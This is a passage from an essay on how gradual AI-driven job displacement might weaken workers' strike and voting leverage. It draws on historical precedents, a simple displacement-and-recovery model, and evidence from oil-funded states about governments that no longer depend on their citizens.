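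But an economic shock can trigger resistance to a gradual change. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years when bad harvests helped to set off the Swing riots. Drago and Laine expect something similar with AI: many companies will keep redundant staff for a while, out of inertia and concern for their image, then dismiss them in a recession or after a bad quarter. If so, years of calm would end with many layoffs in a few months, when losing a job does the most damage. The lack of a rallying event would then delay protest only until the next slump.

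Displacement could also reach small groups one at a time. Suppose AI replaces ten occupations, each with 2 percent of the workforce, one every two years. At any moment only 2 percent of workers are losing their livelihood. The earlier groups have scattered, while the later ones hope to be spared and enjoy cheaper services in the meantime. AT&T replaced its telephone operators city by city and met little resistance. However, later groups can learn from earlier ones if they have an organisation that can act on the lesson. American screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023, before it had replaced many of them, because they already had a union that could stop production.

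Companies may not need to dismiss anyone to reduce their staff. Drago and Laine call their forecast "pyramid replacement" because a large office-based company usually has many junior staff and few senior ones. They expect such a company to hire fewer beginners, then none, so that the lower ranks shrink as people are promoted or leave. If a tenth of a firm's 1,000 employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have about 590 after five years without layoffs. The fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations is consistent with the early part of this forecast, though other causes may have contributed.

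Hiring freezes probably delay protest at work more than anything else does, because people who were never hired have no workmates to organise with. But they and their parents can still vote, so a freeze should delay strikes more than it delays a reaction at elections. That reaction may be unfocused if nobody can tell which employer or technology is to blame.

Partial compensation might delay resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live well on state benefits or investments while their share of economic power shrinks, so that prosperity hides the loss. Von Knebel thinks that elites might provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable kind. But Bismarck's social insurance did not reduce the socialist vote, so benefits do not reliably win loyalty.

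Benefits also change who depends on whom. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to work and cooperate. If citizens live on payments from the government instead, it can threaten to withhold the money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would give the state leverage over the people that redistribution was meant to protect. The legal form of any payment therefore matters, because recipients could defend a guaranteed right in court, at least while the courts remained independent, but not a payment that the government decided each year whether to make.

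The most serious possibility is that people lose leverage before they lose anything they would notice. Suppose a one-day strike at an office costs the employer $100,000 in lost work. If AI can cover 30 percent of that work, the strike costs $70,000, and if it can cover 90 percent, $10,000. The same people could be doing the same jobs for the same pay in all three cases, so employment figures would not change, and the staff might discover that they had lost leverage only by going on strike.

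At the same time, the electricians and technicians who keep data centres running could gain a lot of leverage, because data centres, like the newly electrified Swedish factories, presumably lose a lot of money when they stand idle. But these workers would be a small, well-paid group, and they might not use their leverage to help anyone else.

### An illustration of slow and fast displacement

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of recovery. Suppose a share f of the workforce is displaced each year, and those affected recover at a rate r, by finding work they regard as good enough. After t years, the share still aggrieved is:

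Aggrieved share = (f ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−rt))

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. With r = 0.35, half of any group recovers within about two years, and 38 percent of people displaced at a steady rate over three years have recovered by the end of that period. This is roughly in line with the January 2026 survey of displaced American workers, which implies that about a third of those displaced in the previous three years had fully recovered. That estimate assumes that everyone who had found work matched their old pay as often as the full-time workers did.

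Suppose AI displaces 20 percent of the workforce, either over 20 years (f = 1 percent) or over two years (f = 10 percent).

| Share still aggrieved | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, r = 0.35 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Fast, r = 0.35 | 14.4% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Slow, no recovery | 2% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| Fast, no recovery | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

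When displaced workers eventually find adequate work again, at most about 3 percent of the workforce is aggrieved at once on the slow path, compared with 14 percent on the fast path. The total hardship is the same, since each displaced person spends an average of 2.9 years (1 ÷ 0.35) without adequate work on either path. If a movement needs a tenth of the workforce to be angry at the same time, it can form on the fast path but not on the slow one.

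Without recovery, the slow path also reaches 14 percent, in year 14, so slowness delays the grievance but does not prevent it. Recovery could also get harder over time if AI took over the jobs that displaced people would otherwise move into. If r fell from 0.35 to 0.1 after ten years on the slow path, the aggrieved share would rise from 2.8 percent to about 7 percent by year 20 and still be growing. On the fast path, the model may understate the peak because it assumes that people find work just as quickly when millions are looking at once.

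The effect of a twelve-year delay depends on how much leverage workers have left when it ends. If leverage falls by 5 percent a year, the aggrieved 14 percent would have about 90 percent of their original leverage in year 2 but only 49 percent in year 14. Leverage need not fall at the same rate as jobs are lost, however, because what a strike can achieve depends on what AI can do, while the number of displaced workers depends on how far employers have adopted it. If AI improves slowly, a late movement may still have plenty of leverage. The dangerous case is one in which AI improves quickly but employers adopt it slowly, because people would keep their jobs, and feel secure, for years after they had become easy to replace.

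### What oil states suggest

Rentier states, which get most of their money from resources such as oil, are the nearest existing test of a government that does not need its people's taxes. Many are autocracies, but they may have been autocratic for other reasons. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2009) therefore followed the same countries over long periods and found that they did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources.

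Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed these data, which go back to 1800. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attribute the difference to the events of the 1970s, which allowed governments in developing countries to capture the income from their oil. This makes sense, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money. Ross (2013), reviewing the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but acknowledges unsolved puzzles. Ross is a participant in the dispute, but his side seems to have the better case for recent decades.

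Evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power does not show that oil would destroy an established democracy. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an effective and largely honest civil service long before it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine treat Norway as a best case that few countries could copy.

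Norway shows that a democracy can survive an oil windfall, but its government has never stopped needing its people. Only about 30 percent of government revenue comes from oil, and most of the rest depends on people who work and run businesses. Norwegians also staff the ministries and the army.

Norway also exposes a problem with Drago and Laine's proposed warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. In their account, the curse will be taking hold when government revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia (75 percent from oil) or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining). But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources and are governed very differently. The source of revenue may create a temptation for rulers, but courts, parties and officials strongly influence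 whether they give in to it.

Autocracies also differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who faced a real danger of revolt built a welfare state to prevent it.

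This matches Acemoglu and Robinson's threat theory, except that the government concedes transfers instead of votes. It also suggests that people can get something from a government that does not need their taxes, as long as they can still cause trouble. Drago and Laine reply that rulers could withdraw such benefits later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones might make the threat of revolt no longer credible. The second point is speculative but important, because that threat is the public's only protection in the Omani bargain.

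Much older societies show a similar link between revenue and power. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) uses archaeological remains and texts to score how widely power was shared in 40 observations of 31 past societies. The scores depend, for example, on whether the ruler's palace was more than five times the size of an ordinary house and whether large crowds had somewhere to meet. A government's source of income was the strongest indicator of its score. Governments that relied on their own population's resources tended to share power more than those that relied on external income, which rulers could monopolise.

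The sample is small, and causation could run the other way, since a strong ruler can more easily seize a trade route or a mine. *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026), an Independent Media Institute essay for general readers, goes beyond this evidence in claiming that representation withers when governments stop relying on their people for money, even if formal institutions survive.

Income from AI would differ somewhat from both kinds. A tax on AI companies is a domestic tax, but a handful of firms might pay most of it. Those firms would then have the leverage that taxpayers once had, and they could organise easily because there would be so few of them. The government would still have to bargain with them, but not with most of its citizens.

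### Votes that do not depend on jobs

One reply is that people do not need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, argues that the protection against disempowerment has to be political, and that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects this kind of optimism, arguing that democracies are not built to hold economic power to account. It cites the historian Karl Polanyi's remark that American voters were "powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage.

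American history suggests that people can influence policy even when they cannot strike. The Townsend movement of the 1930s represented people over 60, many of whom had no jobs, yet it pressured Congress into taking pensions seriously. Voters also won an income tax and limits on what railways could charge, although this took decades.

Planters in the cotton South depended on Black workers for generations, yet most of those workers could not vote until 1965, when machines were already picking most of the cotton. They gained political rights after their labour had become less needed, which fits poorly with the view that governments respect people whose labour they need.

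The vote is thus a separate source of leverage, and displacement does not automatically remove it. But it works only if officials count the ballots honestly, courts enforce the law, and police and soldiers obey the winner. If AI took over those jobs and answered only to the people already in office, the right to vote could become worthless even with full employment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger here than it is on taxes. While the vote still works, voters can use it to protect these institutions, though displaced workers who stop voting would give up one of the few kinds of leverage that do not depend on having a job.

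### Reacting to other people's losses

Displacement can also influence the votes of many people who still have their jobs. Hall's Free Systems essay cites the economist George Stigler, who noticed in 1973 that economic downturns move far more votes than the number of people who lose work could explain. Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg later proposed an explanation they call "mecro-economic" voting, in which people judge the national economy by what is happening to those around them and to others like themselves, rather than by official statistics.

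A slow loss may still be noticed, because many people would know someone affected. Suppose every voter has ten friends or relatives in the workforce, and displaced workers are evenly spread. If 3 percent of workers are aggrieved at any given time, as on the slow path, about 26 percent of voters know at least one of them. If 14 percent are aggrieved, about 78 percent do.

In reality, displaced people tend to know one another, because they share workplaces, neighbourhoods and professions, so fewer outsiders would hear of their troubles. People who mainly notice the losses of others like themselves may also ignore trades that seem unlike their own. An accountant might be alarmed when other accountants lose their jobs but not when translators do. The research is about votes for or against the party in power, and voters who punish an incumbent do not have to agree on a remedy. A government could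 therefore lose an election over AI without its successor having any plan to redistribute income.

### When fear comes first

People may also act before they have lost anything. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as "relatively static onlookers". He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but neglect feedback that could slow it, such as protest and political organisation. He compares fear of AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, expecting powerful AI could cause a sudden social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

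In 2026 voters restricted data centres while unemployment was low, which partly supports Jedlička's view. However, many of those voters were worried about electricity bills and local control, and in experiments, telling people about automation mostly had little effect on the policies they wanted. Jedlička accepts that fear turns into a demand for help only with organisations and a shared explanation, and that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than what caused them.

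Jedlička's historical evidence is weaker. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as reasons to expect revolt, but both groups acted after their wages or winter work had suffered, and the authorities defeated them. These cases show that people resist, but not that they resist early or succeed. He also expects resistance to provoke opposition from employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI. They could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with money and political connections. If adoption is slow, that bloc has more time to grow. Its strength will probably vary between countries, and he suggests that the European Union's social protections might soften the conflict there.

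The Pacific longshoremen are a better precedent for acting on a forecast, since they negotiated their agreement on machinery before containers transformed the docks. They could do this because their union had leaders whose job was to look ahead, members who would follow them, and employers who still needed the workers' consent. Most office workers exposed to AI have no such organisation. If they start organising only when layoffs reach them, their employers may no longer need their labour.
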